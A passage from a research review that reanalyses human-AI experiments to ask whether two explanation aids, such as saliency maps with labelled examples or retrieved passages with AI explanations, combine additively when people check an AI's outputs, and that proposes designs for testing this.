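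The highlights work much like a saliency map. The evidence resembles a set of labelled examples, because each snippet comes from a training text whose label matches the computer's answer.

Each aid could be on or off, which made eight conditions. The program chose a condition at random for each question, so the same player could see all eight. Feng and Boyd-Graber acknowledge that the changing screen may have confused people. After dropping players who had answered very few questions, they had 1,983 answers from 30 experts recruited through a Quizbowl forum and 600 from 30 novices on Mechanical Turk.

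They then fitted a linear model that predicted whether the player answered correctly. It had a separate coefficient for each aid and each combination of aids, and adjusted for the player, the question and how much of the question the player had seen. They subtracted the coefficients of the single aids from the coefficient of their combination to get the combination's extra effect, which they call "combo gain" or "combo loss". For example, if highlights added 0.05 to the probability of a correct answer, evidence added 0.04, and the two together added 0.12, the combo gain would be 0.03.

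This equals the interaction only if every coefficient measures the difference from having no aid. Feng and Boyd-Graber describe the model's constant as accuracy without any help, but they also list the no-aid condition among the eight that have their own coefficients. If that coefficient isn't zero, it has to be added to the combo gain to get the interaction. With a no-aid coefficient of −0.04, the gain of 0.03 in the example would become an interaction of −0.01.

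Highlights were the most helpful single aid for experts, and combining them with evidence brought an extra gain. For novices, evidence was the most helpful single aid. Adding highlights to it brought no extra gain, and the combined effect of guesses and evidence was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experts know when they can safely look away from the question, while novices may have had too much to read.

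The paper discusses only the direction of these combination effects and reports no significance tests for them. Chance could explain much of what it found, since there were only about 248 expert answers and 75 novice answers per condition. If players were right about half the time, the interaction between two aids would have a standard error of roughly 6 percentage points for experts and 12 for novices, before any adjustment for players and questions. Among novices, the experiment could easily miss a 10-point interaction or show one that isn't there. The difference between experts and novices is even less certain, and it may not be due to skill, because the experts played against each other and the novices played alone.

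Players who had both highlights and evidence saw marked words in the evidence as well as the question, which made the two texts easier to compare. Neither aid provided these additional highlights by itself, and the experts' extra gain could come from them. Similarly, the group with both aids in the image experiments saw maps that no other group saw.

Adjusting for how much of the question players had seen causes a further problem, because the aids also affected when players buzzed. Novices buzzed much later than experts without aids but at about the same point with them, although novices were still less accurate. The coefficients therefore compare people who buzzed at the same point but might not have done so with a different set of aids.

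The model also does not separate questions the computer got right from those it got wrong, so a combo gain could mean that players caught more of the computer's errors or that they accepted more of its correct guesses. Feng and Boyd-Graber do look at when players buzzed on right and wrong guesses, and conclude that novices trusted the computer too much early in the question, while experts tended to ignore its bad suggestions.

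Experts sometimes ignored good suggestions too. On a question about Copernicus, the computer guessed correctly, and its evidence mentioned the same unusual preface as the question. But the snippet described the preface as "not actually by him", and three experts who saw it rejected the correct guess. On a question about Thoreau's *Civil Disobedience*, the evidence helped. All three experts who saw it answered correctly before half of the question had appeared, while nobody without it was right until 72% had appeared.

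### Passages and explanations for checking claims

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran a text-based experiment that included all four groups of a 2×2 design. Each of the 80 participants, 16 per group, judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a collection written to fool people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

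One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, averaging 188 words each, that a search model had retrieved. A third saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, which gave a verdict on the claim and reasons for it. A fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. (The fifth group saw two explanations by GPT-3.5, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.)

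Retrieved passages are evidence about a claim rather than labelled examples. A passage about Voyager 2 helps a reader decide whether the claim about Neptune is true, and it would help just as much if no AI had judged the claim. It doesn't show how GPT-3.5 separates true claims from false ones. The experiment is therefore relevant to whether two aids can add up, but not to what happens when a person has both a saliency map and worked examples.

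The explanation also isn't quite an aid in the earlier sense, because it gave people GPT-3.5's verdict together with its reasons. People with no aid or with passages alone never saw the verdict, so they were judging the claim rather than the AI. The experiment can't separate the effect of the verdict from that of the reasons.

GPT-3.5 judged 78% of the claims correctly. Si and colleagues report people's accuracy separately for the claims it got right and the claims it got wrong. The last column, which is not from their paper, adds the effects of the two aids in percentage points.

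| Correct judgements | No aid | Passages | Explanation | Both | Both, if additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 87% | 105% |
| Explanation wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 43% | 40% |

When the explanation was right, the interaction was 87 − 79 − 87 + 61 = −18 points. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 7 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −31 to −5. The aids therefore look clearly sub-additive, but scores could not exceed 100%, and additive effects would have required 105% with both aids. Even perfect scores with both aids would have given an interaction of −5.

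The result is less clear on scales that account for the 100% ceiling. People with both aids would score 93% if each aid independently removed its own share of mistakes, and 94% if the effects added up in log-odds. They actually scored 87%, which is 6 or 7 points lower. The shortfall against independence has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could explain it, and the log-odds interaction is not quite statistically significant either. The results are consistent with a large overlap between the aids, but they don't rule out independence.

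When the explanation was wrong, the interaction is 43 − 54 − 35 + 49 = +3 points. This is close to additive, since adding the effects gives 40% in either percentage points or log-odds. However, each participant judged only four or five claims of this kind, so the standard error is about 11 points and the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +25.

That interval includes very different possibilities. If passages didn't help people who were reading a wrong explanation, people with both aids would score 35%, the same as with the explanation alone, and the interaction would be −5. If passages completely undid the harm of the explanation, people with both aids would score 54%, and the interaction would be +14. Sixteen people per group are too few to tell which of these is true.

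### What "no complementary benefits" means

Si and colleagues conclude that passages and explanations together offer "no complementary benefits" compared with passages alone. They base this on the better-single-aid test, which compares the group given both aids with each group given only one. Two aids can be perfectly additive and still fail this test if one helps very little.

The comparisons are also too imprecise to rule out a benefit. When the explanation was right, people with both aids scored 8 points higher than people with passages alone, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +18. When the explanation was wrong, they scored 11 points lower, with a wider interval.

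Taken at face value, these two differences imply that with 78% of explanations right, as in the experiment, people with both aids would judge about 77% of all claims correctly, compared with about 73% for people with passages alone. This advantage would disappear if explanations were wrong more than 42% of the time. Even at the experiment's error rate of 22%, it would disappear if misjudging a claim because of a wrong explanation were more than about 2.6 times as bad as misjudging any other claim, which is realistic for many kinds of oversight.

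The explanation looks less helpful when judged by d′, which measures how well people told GPT-3.5's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Disagreeing with GPT-3.5 counts here as a hit when it is wrong and as a false alarm when it is right. Calculated from the published averages, d′ is about 0.25 with no aid, 0.74 with the explanation, 0.91 with passages and 0.95 with both, each with a standard error of around 0.2. People with passages alone therefore did about as well on this measure as people who also had the explanation. Adding the explanation mainly made people more likely to agree with GPT-3.5, which raised their accuracy on claims it got right and lowered it on claims it got wrong.

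The comments that participants wrote after each claim support this reading. When people with both aids overruled a wrong explanation, 63.5% of their comments cited the passages and only 15.9% cited a contradiction within the explanation. People without passages had to depend on such contradictions more often (40.7%). In one such contradiction, GPT-3.5 called a claim false and then gave details about a man's death and burial that showed it was true.

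The two aids also shared a source, because GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations from the same ten passages that participants saw. The passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and GPT-3.5 was right on 80.4% of those, compared with 67.6% of the others. People's accuracy also dropped when evidence was missing, whether they had passages, an explanation or both. Both aids were therefore weakest on the same claims, so one was unlikely to make up for the other. An explanation based on a different search might combine with the passages differently.

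Results for the two-sided explanations were close to those for passages. People who saw arguments for and against the claim judged 56% of claims correctly when the ordinary explanation was wrong and 73% when it was right. This format also combines two aids, but no group saw only the supporting or only the opposing argument, so we can't calculate an interaction between them. It reduced over-reliance, but it also lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on claims where the ordinary explanation was right.

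### When everybody can open the evidence

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested how explanations affect people who already have evidence. The study gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, everyone saw a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open language model, with a score for the model's certainty, and could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. About a third also got an explanation of the verdict, another third got an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the rest got no explanation.

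Warren and colleagues' task is closer to ordinary oversight than Si and colleagues' task, because people had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The researchers had first planned to ask whether each claim was true. In trial sessions, people answered by reading the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers asked for this decision instead and limited people to five minutes per claim.

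The explanations had no clear effect on these decisions:

| Used the AI's verdict | No explanation | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |

If choosing more research counts as suspecting an error, d′ is about 1.0 in all three groups. People could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and about equally well with either explanation or none.

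But the explanations did change how people used the evidence. Every group had the same documents, but 83% of participants without an explanation opened all of them, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Warren and colleagues suggest that an explanation, or an explanation and one document, was often enough for people to decide. A similar experiment with all four conditions could therefore find the aids sub-additive just because people with explanations read less of the evidence, even if the benefits would add up for somebody who read everything.

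Warren and colleagues also argue that access to evidence may keep explanations from causing over-reliance. Consistent with this, explanations of the verdict raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points. But the experiment had no groups without evidence, so it couldn't test the claim. Evidence would be protective if the same explanation raised acceptance by much more, say 20 points, among people who couldn't open the documents. If the increase were 4 points for them too, the effects of the two aids would be additive and evidence would offer no such protection.

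Earlier experiments found more over-reliance, but they differed in other ways. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, adding an explanation to passages lowered accuracy by 11 points when the explanation was wrong, but the explanation also revealed the AI's verdict for the first time. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people saw the verdict with or without the explanation, so the explanation added only reasons. If verdicts cause most of the harm, both results make sense without any interaction between explanations and evidence.

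Warren and colleagues also found that all but three of their participants opened at least one evidence document, while in studies they cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. They attribute their higher rate partly to having put the documents on the same screen. The interaction they measured may therefore not apply to a chatbot that only lists links.

### Larger bundles of assistance

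*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studies amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems that may be more capable than the people supervising them. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, asked people to check single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's chatbot. They trained another AI to help by searching the web, picking out quotations, reasoning about each factual claim and giving a verdict. This assistant judged 87.7% of the 1,918 test sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average person.

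The assistant did much worse on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It judged only 60.5% of them correctly, fewer than people did without help. Jain and colleagues therefore let the assistant decide the other sentences and tested which kind of assistance would help people with these 280. One group worked unaided, and nine others saw different parts of the assistant's output.

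People judging whether a sentence was accurate were right 67.3% of the time without help. Those who saw search results scored 68.7%, and those who saw search results with selected quotations scored 73.3% (p = .023). Six other combinations of aids, some of them fuller, included the assistant's reasoning, verdict or confidence score. People given these did slightly better than people without help, but none of the differences were significant. People who saw a debate, with one case for the sentence being accurate and one against, scored 64.9%.

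The direct comparisons don't establish that more material cancels the benefit of quotations, although the results seem to suggest it. Search results with quotations were significantly better than only two of the other forms of assistance, the debate and a verdict with a confidence score. The verdict with a confidence score contained no quotations, so that comparison doesn't test the effect of adding reasoning or a verdict to them. Search results with quotations were also not significantly better than search results alone.

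The benefit of quotations is uncertain. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance. If none of them had worked, nine independent tests would still have had a 37% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05. When they repeated the comparison with a bonus for accuracy, quotations raised the score from 68.9% to 72.4%, but the increase was not significant. In a later round, open to people who had already practised the task, unaided accuracy was 74.1%. Quotations no longer helped, and the assistant's full output now lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004). If practice changes an aid's effect, it could also change how that aid interacts with another.

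Most of the bundles can't show whether the aids interact, because they add one piece of information to another without testing each separately. Quotations always came with search results, for example, so nobody saw quotations alone. But four of the groups, all of which saw the assistant's verdict, form a 2×2 experiment. One group also saw its confidence score, one saw its evidence and reasoning, one saw both and one saw neither. Jain and colleagues compared these groups with unaided people but didn't test the interaction.

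The next table shows how each of the four kinds of assistance changed people's accuracy when the assistant was wrong, in log-odds relative to no assistance. For the verdict alone, Jain and colleagues give only a range that covers several groups.

| Assistant wrong | Without confidence score | With confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | −0.34 to −0.17 | −0.36 |
| Verdict, evidence and reasoning | −0.77 | −0.64 |

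The interaction is therefore between about +0.15 and +0.32. If the groups were about equally precise, the published standard errors imply a standard error of roughly 0.25 for the interaction, so there is no clear departure from additivity. A positive interaction would mean that the confidence score did slightly less harm, or a little good, when people also had the evidence and reasoning. All four groups did worse on these sentences than unaided people, though the difference was not significant for the group that saw only the verdict.

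We would learn little about confidence scores in general even from a precise estimate. Jain and colleagues selected sentences on which the assistant had low confidence, so the score was always between 50% and 62%. People could tell from it that the assistant was unreliable on these sentences, but they could hardly use it to work out which verdicts were wrong.

In 2026, Jain also led a follow-up with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected questions on factual knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. For the questions on which the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test questions, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

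Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's first answer was right (p = .006) and by 5.3 points where it was wrong (p = .213). Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of over-reliance, and they also observed people fixing on the first answer even when the second was correct. However, the 12-point difference between the two gains could be chance, since its standard error, estimated from the p-values, is about 8 points. On average, the two answers did not make people less accurate on questions where the first was wrong.

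The experiment doesn't test whether the effects of answers and explanations add up, because people always saw the two together. The whole gain could have come from the answers. A group that saw the two answers without explanations would show what the explanations contributed, but a full 2×2 design would also need a group that saw the explanations without the answers. Such a group is hard to arrange because an explanation usually reveals the answer. Showing everyone the model's answers and varying two other aids, such as explanations and retrieved passages, would be easier and closer to what an overseer sees on the screen.

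## Why would two aids overlap or interfere?

In the experiment by Folke and colleagues, examples added almost nothing for people who already had a map. Si and colleagues found a similar overlap between passages and explanations when the explanations were correct. Several mechanisms could produce such results, and a developer would respond differently to each. If the second aid repeats the first, the developer should replace it with something else. If people don't look at the second aid, a shorter version might be enough.

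### The aids may contain the same information

Suppose the map and the examples each give a person a rough impression of how likely the AI is to be wrong, and either impression alone would allow the same discrimination, d′. An ideal observer, meaning someone who makes the best possible use of the evidence, would average the two. Averaging keeps the gap between error trials and correct trials the same but cancels some of the noise. How much it cancels depends on the noise correlation, ρ, which measures how far the two impressions err in the same direction on the same picture:

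$$d'_{\text{both}} = d' \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

Adding the second aid multiplies d′ by 1.41 when ρ = 0, but by only 1.05 when ρ = 0.8. For someone who can't discriminate at all without aids, the effects are additive only if the second aid doubles d′. This requires ρ = −0.5, which means one impression tends to be too high where the other is too low. Even for an ideal observer, then, two unrelated aids have a sub-additive effect on d′.

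Overseers usually have their own impression too. The next table shows an invented case in which the person's impression and each aid would separately give a d′ of 1, and the person's errors are unrelated to those of the aids.

| Evidence used | d′ |
|---|---|
| Own impression | 1.00 |
| Own impression and one aid | 1.41 |
| Own impression and both aids, ρ = 0 | 1.73 |
| Own impression and both aids, ρ = 0.8 | 1.45 |
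| The same, but the person treats the aids as unrelated | 1.40 |

Additivity would give 1.83 with both aids. If the aids are unrelated, the result falls 0.10 short of that, a gap that an experiment as small as Folke and colleagues' could not detect. If ρ is 0.8, the second aid adds only 0.04.

The last row shows results for people who count the same evidence twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect. They give too much weight to what the aids have in common and too little to their own impression, so they do slightly worse with two aids than with one.

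Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out the cost of this mistake for a person who combines their own information with an AI's recommendation. The person is estimating a quantity, and the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda\,\tau_A}{T}\right)$$

Here λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and T is the sum of three precisions (inverse variances): τ₀ for the person's starting belief, τ_H for their own information and τ_A for the AI's signal. If the sources were separate, λ would be 0 and the error would be 1/T. Any error above 1/T is the penalty for overlap. With τ₀ = τ_H = 1, the person's error without the AI is 0.50. A weaker signal (τ_A = 0.5) that mostly repeats what they know (λ = 0.9) raises the error to 0.54. If they allowed for the repetition,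 their error would be 0.498, slightly better than without the AI. In this model, a weak signal increases the person's error whenever λ is above one half.

The same calculation covers a second aid if τ_H describes what the person knows after using the first. But Amin and colleagues base their assumption that people neglect correlation on earlier experiments and don't test it themselves. Tardiff, Kang and Gold (2025), in *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, found that people can take correlation into account. They showed 100 participants pairs of stars whose positions gave noisy evidence about whether the source was on the left or the right. The correlation between the two positions changed from trial to trial without warning. The ideal weight for a pair is proportional to 1/(1 + ρ), so a pair with a correlation of 0.8 should get about 56% of the weight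 of an uncorrelated pair. Participants came close to the ideal weights, behaving roughly as if they had judged each correlation to be 90% of its true size.

That result may not carry over to oversight. In the star task, a new pair appeared every fifth of a second, so people could see how closely the two positions moved together. An overseer sees one map and one set of photographs per decision and has no obvious way to tell how often both mislead in the same direction.

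Shared information also doesn't explain the image results well. An ideal observer can ignore a useless aid, so redundancy alone can't explain why examples lowered discrimination in the experiment by Folke and colleagues. Double counting could explain it, but it would also have to explain why the two aids' effects overlapped mostly in how suspicious people became.

To test whether shared information causes the overlap, researchers could replace one aid with another that is equally useful on its own but draws on different evidence. The overlap should shrink if shared information is the cause. If people count the same evidence twice, they should also be more confident with both aids than with one, even where they are no more accurate.

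### The aids may correct the same assumption

Two aids can contain quite different information and still overlap if both help by stopping people from projecting their own beliefs onto the AI. Once a map has persuaded someone that the AI doesn't process pictures as they do, examples that would have persuaded them of the same thing add little.

There is some evidence that both aids work this way. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, both weakened the tendency to miss the AI's errors in familiar categories, though examples had less than half the effect of maps (0.33 against 0.70 in log-odds). They did not report whether examples still had this effect for people who had a map.

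Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned belief projection into a model that predicts people's answers picture by picture. A person starts by expecting the AI to answer as they would. They then compare the AI's saliency map with the map they would have drawn themselves to justify each label, and update their expectation by Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

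where x is the picture, c is a label and e is the AI's map. P(c | x) is the expectation without a map, and p(e | c, x) measures how well the AI's map matches the one the person would have drawn for label c. The worse the match, the lower this value, and it falls exponentially.

To measure the parts of the formula, the researchers asked 41 people to predict the AI's answers to 89 pictures without a map, and 137 others to mark the regions that mattered for one of the two labels. They then compared the model's predictions with the answers of 46 people who saw the AI's maps. Without maps, people expected the AI to be right on 73% of the pictures, but it was right on only 34%. With maps, people's predictions were about 14 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. The model predicted a gain of 12 points and a loss of 2.

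Across pictures, the model's predictions correlated strongly with people's answers (0.86). Some of this correlation is expected, because the model starts from answers that people gave without a map. In a stricter comparison, the full model predicted people's answers significantly better than a model that ignores the map (p = .006).

The theory covers only maps, and its most natural extension to a second aid doesn't predict overlap. Suppose someone thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that the AI will call the barn a "barn" rather than a "flagpole", but the map is eight times as likely if the answer is "flagpole". The odds become 4 to 8, which gives "flagpole" a probability of 67%. If the examples count as separate evidence, they multiply the odds again, so the effects of the two aids add in log-odds.

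The aids overlap if they change the starting odds instead. The 4 to 1 odds came from assuming that the AI sees what the person sees. If a map leads someone to drop that assumption, the odds may fall to 1 to 1, and examples that only challenge the same assumption would not change them further.

People must drop the assumption selectively, perhaps when something in the picture or on the map looks odd. In the experiment by Folke and colleagues, people with a map predicted 49% of the adversarial errors, and guessing alone can't explain their results. If they had picked a label at random whenever they stopped projecting, they would have had to stop on 98% of the pictures to predict that many errors. They would then have got about half of the correct trials wrong, but they got only 5% wrong.

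With that qualification, a shared correction explains the image results better than shared information does, because it predicts that the aids will overlap mainly in how much suspicion they create. It also predicts the most overlap in familiar categories, where people have firm views to project. An experimenter could test this explanation by telling half the participants at the start how often the AI is wrong. That should make part of the correction in advance, so each aid should help less and the two should overlap less.

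### People may not use both aids

The third possibility is that people stop looking once they feel sure enough. Suppose someone would be right 50% of the time unaided, 70% after reading either of two aids and 80% after reading both, and they think an aid is worth the effort of reading only if it adds more than 15 points. They will read one aid, which adds 20 points, and skip the other, which would add only 10. In an experiment, people given both aids will then score 70%, and the second aid will look redundant even though it contains useful new information.

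The fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues shows how much time a second aid can add. People took an average of 2.5 minutes per claim with passages, 1.0 minutes with an explanation and 2.7 minutes with both. In an hour, someone could check about 60 claims with explanations, 24 with passages or 22 with both.

Si and colleagues take the longer time with both aids as a sign that people read both. The evidence for this is weak because, with 16 people per group, the extra 0.2 minutes has a standard error of about 0.4. People may have spent no extra time, or most of a minute more. The explanations in the combined group also contained citations to the passages, which may have helped people find the relevant paragraph sooner.

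People's comments suggest that they gave the passages most of their attention. When people with both aids misjudged a claim that the explanation got right, it was most often because they had misread the evidence (38.1%). People with only the explanation most often made this mistake because they relied on their own knowledge or guessed (46.4%). Warren and colleagues found that attention shifted the other way, with people opening fewer of the documents when they had an explanation. Either shift could make two useful aids look redundant. But reading for longer may not have helped much, because the time people spent on a claim was only weakly related to their accuracy (r = 0.15 with both aids).

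Limited attention can also cause interference. If some people look only at the less useful aid, the group with both aids will do worse than the group with only the better one. In the simplest version, each person with both aids uses just one, so the group's score is a mixture of the two single-aid scores. The results from Folke and colleagues don't fit this version. On adversarial errors, people with both aids scored 47%, which would mean that about 86% of them used the map (49% alone) and the rest used the examples (35% alone). On correct trials, they scored 88%, the same as people with only examples, which would mean that hardly anyone used the map. A fixed preference can't explain both results, but people might still choose an aid according to the picture.

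An experimenter could present the aids one after the other, with a minimum time for each. This should remove most of any overlap caused by people skipping an aid, but would leave any overlap caused by information the aids share.

### The second aid may have little left to teach

Education researchers have studied a similar problem in the classroom, called the redundancy effect. Extra material that repeats what students can already understand takes up their attention, so they learn less. The same might happen when a developer adds an explanation to a set of examples.

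Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, pooled 55 studies and found that worked examples raised students' results by an average of 0.48 standard deviations. Some of the studies paired the examples with self-explanation prompts, which ask students to explain the solution to themselves. According to an earlier poster with the same title (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022), such prompts could be expected to help because they encourage students to connect the steps of a solution with the ideas behind them. But examples with prompts had a smaller effect than examples without them. The researchers suspected that students' own explanations were often poor, according to Learning and the Brain, a website for teachers.

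This doesn't establish that prompts do harm, because the comparison is between studies, and those with prompts may have differed in other ways, such as the students' age or the problems' difficulty. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) reports another meta-analysis, in which self-explanation prompts had an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations when students studied worked examples, 0.48 when they solved problems and 0.79 when they studied a text. Prompts may therefore still help students who have worked examples, but less than they help students who have only a text. The benefits of prompts and worked examples would then be sub-additive, although this comparison is also between studies.

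Written explanations are closer to what an AI system provides than prompts are. Wittwer and Renkl's 2010 meta-analysis covered studies in which teachers or textbooks added explanations to examples. In the six studies where the comparison group had to explain the examples to themselves, the added explanations made no difference. So an explanation may be redundant for people who would have worked it out anyway.

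The labelled examples in the AI experiments resemble worked examples only loosely, because they contain no steps and the viewer has to infer the rule. Students learn a correct method that they later use without the example, whereas an overseer has to learn how a system that is sometimes wrong behaves, usually with the aid still on the screen. In the maths studies, Barbieri and colleagues found that correct examples alone worked better than incorrect ones or a mixture, but an overseer who never sees the AI's mistakes can hardly learn where it makes them.

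The education research therefore makes overlap plausible for people who are learning how an AI behaves, but it is much less informative about a single decision. In the larger image experiment, each picture came with its own examples and people never found out whether their predictions were right, so they had little chance to learn from one picture to the next.

Research on teaching also suggests that extra guidance becomes redundant sooner for people who already know the subject. But in Feng and Boyd-Graber's quiz results, experts seemed to gain more than novices from combining highlights with evidence, although those estimates are very rough.

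If redundancy in learning causes the overlap, the overlap should remain when people later judge new cases without aids. That test has no aids to skip or be distracted by, but an aid that people skipped while learning would also have taught them nothing. An experimenter would therefore have to make sure that people studied both.

### The aids may conflict

The map on the barn photograph suggests that the AI looked at the wrong object, while the two flagpole photographs make "flagpole" seem more sensible. Someone judging the label therefore has one reason to reject it and one to accept it.

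In the prediction task, the same two aids can both give people a reason to choose "flagpole". They may still conflict if people focus on the two photographs of barns. Yang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce what people already believe when the AI is correct. If examples do the same when the AI is wrong, people who see how closely the target resembles the other barns will be surer that the AI will say "barn".

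Two aids that conflict can still combine additively. If a map raises the share of wrong labels that people reject by 10 percentage points and examples lower it by 10, additive effects would cancel out, and people given both aids would reject the same share as people given neither. An interaction appears when people resolve the conflict by discarding one of the aids. It is −10 points if they discard the map and +10 if they discard the examples.

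The available results don't show which of these happens. In the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, maps and examples had opposite effects on whether people took correct advice. People with both aids behaved as if they had discarded the maps, but the interaction could easily be due to chance. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, passages and wrong explanations also had opposite effects, and their combined effect was close to the sum of their separate effects. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out an interaction in either direction.

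People should be slower and less confident when the two aids conflict, and more confident when they agree. Conflict should also occur only on certain pictures. In the study by Yang, Folke and Shafto, the maps lowered people's accuracy on 33 of the 89 pictures. The model uses people's drawings to predict which label each map will favour, and an experimenter could ask a separate group in advance which label each set of examples favours. If conflict causes the interaction, the interaction should be concentrated on the pictures where the two labels differ.

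### When aids should reinforce each other

Some aids are useful only to people who know how to interpret them. A person has to know the right features to notice that a map marks the wrong ones, so Yang and colleagues expected maps to work best in familiar categories. Someone who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart gains little from a map that marks the dog's coat. Four labelled photographs could teach them whether the coat distinguishes the breeds, which would make the map informative.

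In unfamiliar categories, the two aids together should therefore help more than the sum of their separate effects, at least when the examples show the differences clearly. Folke and colleagues were unlikely to find this, because their pictures seem to have been easy to recognise. Yang and colleagues included unfamiliar categories but did not report how maps and examples interacted in them. A suitable test would check whether the benefit is greatest among people who know least about the categories, which is the opposite of what a shared correction predicts.

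Aids can also reinforce each other when a person needs a lot of evidence before acting. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick patients and 1% of the healthy ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83.1% after two. If doctors treat a patient only when disease is more likely than not, they treat after two flags but not after one, so each flag is useful only in combination with the other.

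The same could happen with an AI that is rarely wrong. An overseer might reasonably ignore one odd-looking map, or one set of unconvincing examples, but overrule the AI when both look wrong. This works only if the aids' mistakes are largely unrelated, because two aids that mislead people on the same cases would raise false alarms together. Amin and colleagues also prove that there is no general limit on the size of such effects. To someone who has other information, a signal can be worth nothing or many times what it is worth alone, depending on the problem.

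Opposite interactions can cancel out in an average. Suppose the combined benefit of a map and examples is 10 points less than the sum of their separate benefits in familiar categories, but 10 points more in unfamiliar ones. In an experiment with equal numbers of both, the average interaction will be zero.

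## Which conditions must an experiment include to detect an interaction?

Two aids can overlap because they give the same information, because they prompt the same correction, or because people aren't paying attention, so an experiment has to help separate these causes. Casolin and colleagues came closest to the right design, although their examples were unlabelled and their combined condition used different maps. In a cleaner version, people would accept or reject each of a classifier's labels, such as "flagpole" on a picture of a barn. They would have a saliency map, labelled examples, both or neither.

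### Why all four groups are necessary

Suppose people reject 70% of the wrong labels with the map, 70% with examples and 80% with both. If people without aids reject 60%, the aids are additive in percentage points. If they reject 50%, the interaction is −10 points, and if they reject 65%, it is +5. A researcher without the no-aid group would know that a second aid is worth 10 points but not whether the aids overlap. Leaving out any other group also makes the interaction impossible to calculate:

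| Missing group | What the experiment can still measure |
|---|---|
| No aid | What each aid adds to the other |
| Map only | What examples do alone, and what the map adds to them |
| Examples only | What the map does alone, and what examples add to it |
| Both | What each aid does alone |

One of the groups can be hard to create when one aid repeats what another contains. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of a program that forecasts a household's electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, took the place of human readers and judged how far off each forecast was. The explanations described the forecast's SHAP values and the program's error statistics in prose, so a reader given only the explanation would have learned much of what those two aids contain. The study therefore tested explanations only on readers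 who already had the SHAP values and error statistics. Accuracy was 39.2% with the explanation and 41.7% without it. This comparison measures what an explanation adds to the other two aids, but not how it interacts with them. Maps and photographs don't repeat each other as directly, so all four groups are possible.

The same experiment contains a complete 2×2 design for the SHAP values and the error statistics. The models were right 35.8% of the time with neither, 38.3% with SHAP values, 39.2% with statistics and 41.7% with both, so the interaction is zero. But none of these differences was statistically significant, and two aids that had no effect, alone or together, would also give an interaction of zero. Researchers should first check in a pilot that each aid has an effect, unless their theory is that the aids work only in combination.

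### The task and the pictures

Participants should see the AI's label, as an overseer would, so that an aid can't help just by revealing it. They also need to know what they are trying to achieve. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers can't call people's decisions poor unless they gave those people enough information to recognise a good one. Researchers should therefore tell every group roughly how often the AI is wrong and how much worse it is to accept a wrong label than to reject a correct one. Without this information, the experiment could still show that an aid changes decisions, but not that people without the aid decide badly.

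The experiment must include pictures the AI gets right, since otherwise people who simply became more suspicious of the AI would seem better at spotting its errors. With 80 pictures, an error rate of 10% gives each person only 8 errors, while 30% gives 24. Kayser and colleagues chose 30% to get enough errors without making the AI look too unreliable. Because an aid's effect on overall accuracy depends on the error rate, a better design would give half the participants a low rate and half a high one.

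The experiment should also include several kinds of error, grouped by how a person could notice them. Anyone can see that a barn is not a flagpole, but only some people can tell two breeds of terrier apart, and sometimes the map highlights the right object even though the label is wrong. Each kind of error needs correct trials with similar pictures, so that an unusual photograph doesn't itself suggest a mistake. Separating adversarial errors from ordinary ones seems less useful, since Yang, Folke and Shafto saw no clear difference between the two in a pilot and pooled them.

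If someone accepts a wrong label, they may have followed the AI or made the same mistake independently. Recording their answer before they see the label, as Casolin and colleagues did, helps distinguish the two. But giving a first answer can change how people treat the AI. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance. An aid that increases over-reliance might then look safer than it would be for an overseer who sees the label immediately. An experiment can test for this by asking a random half of the participants for a first answer and checking whether the interaction differs between the halves.

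### What else changes when both aids appear

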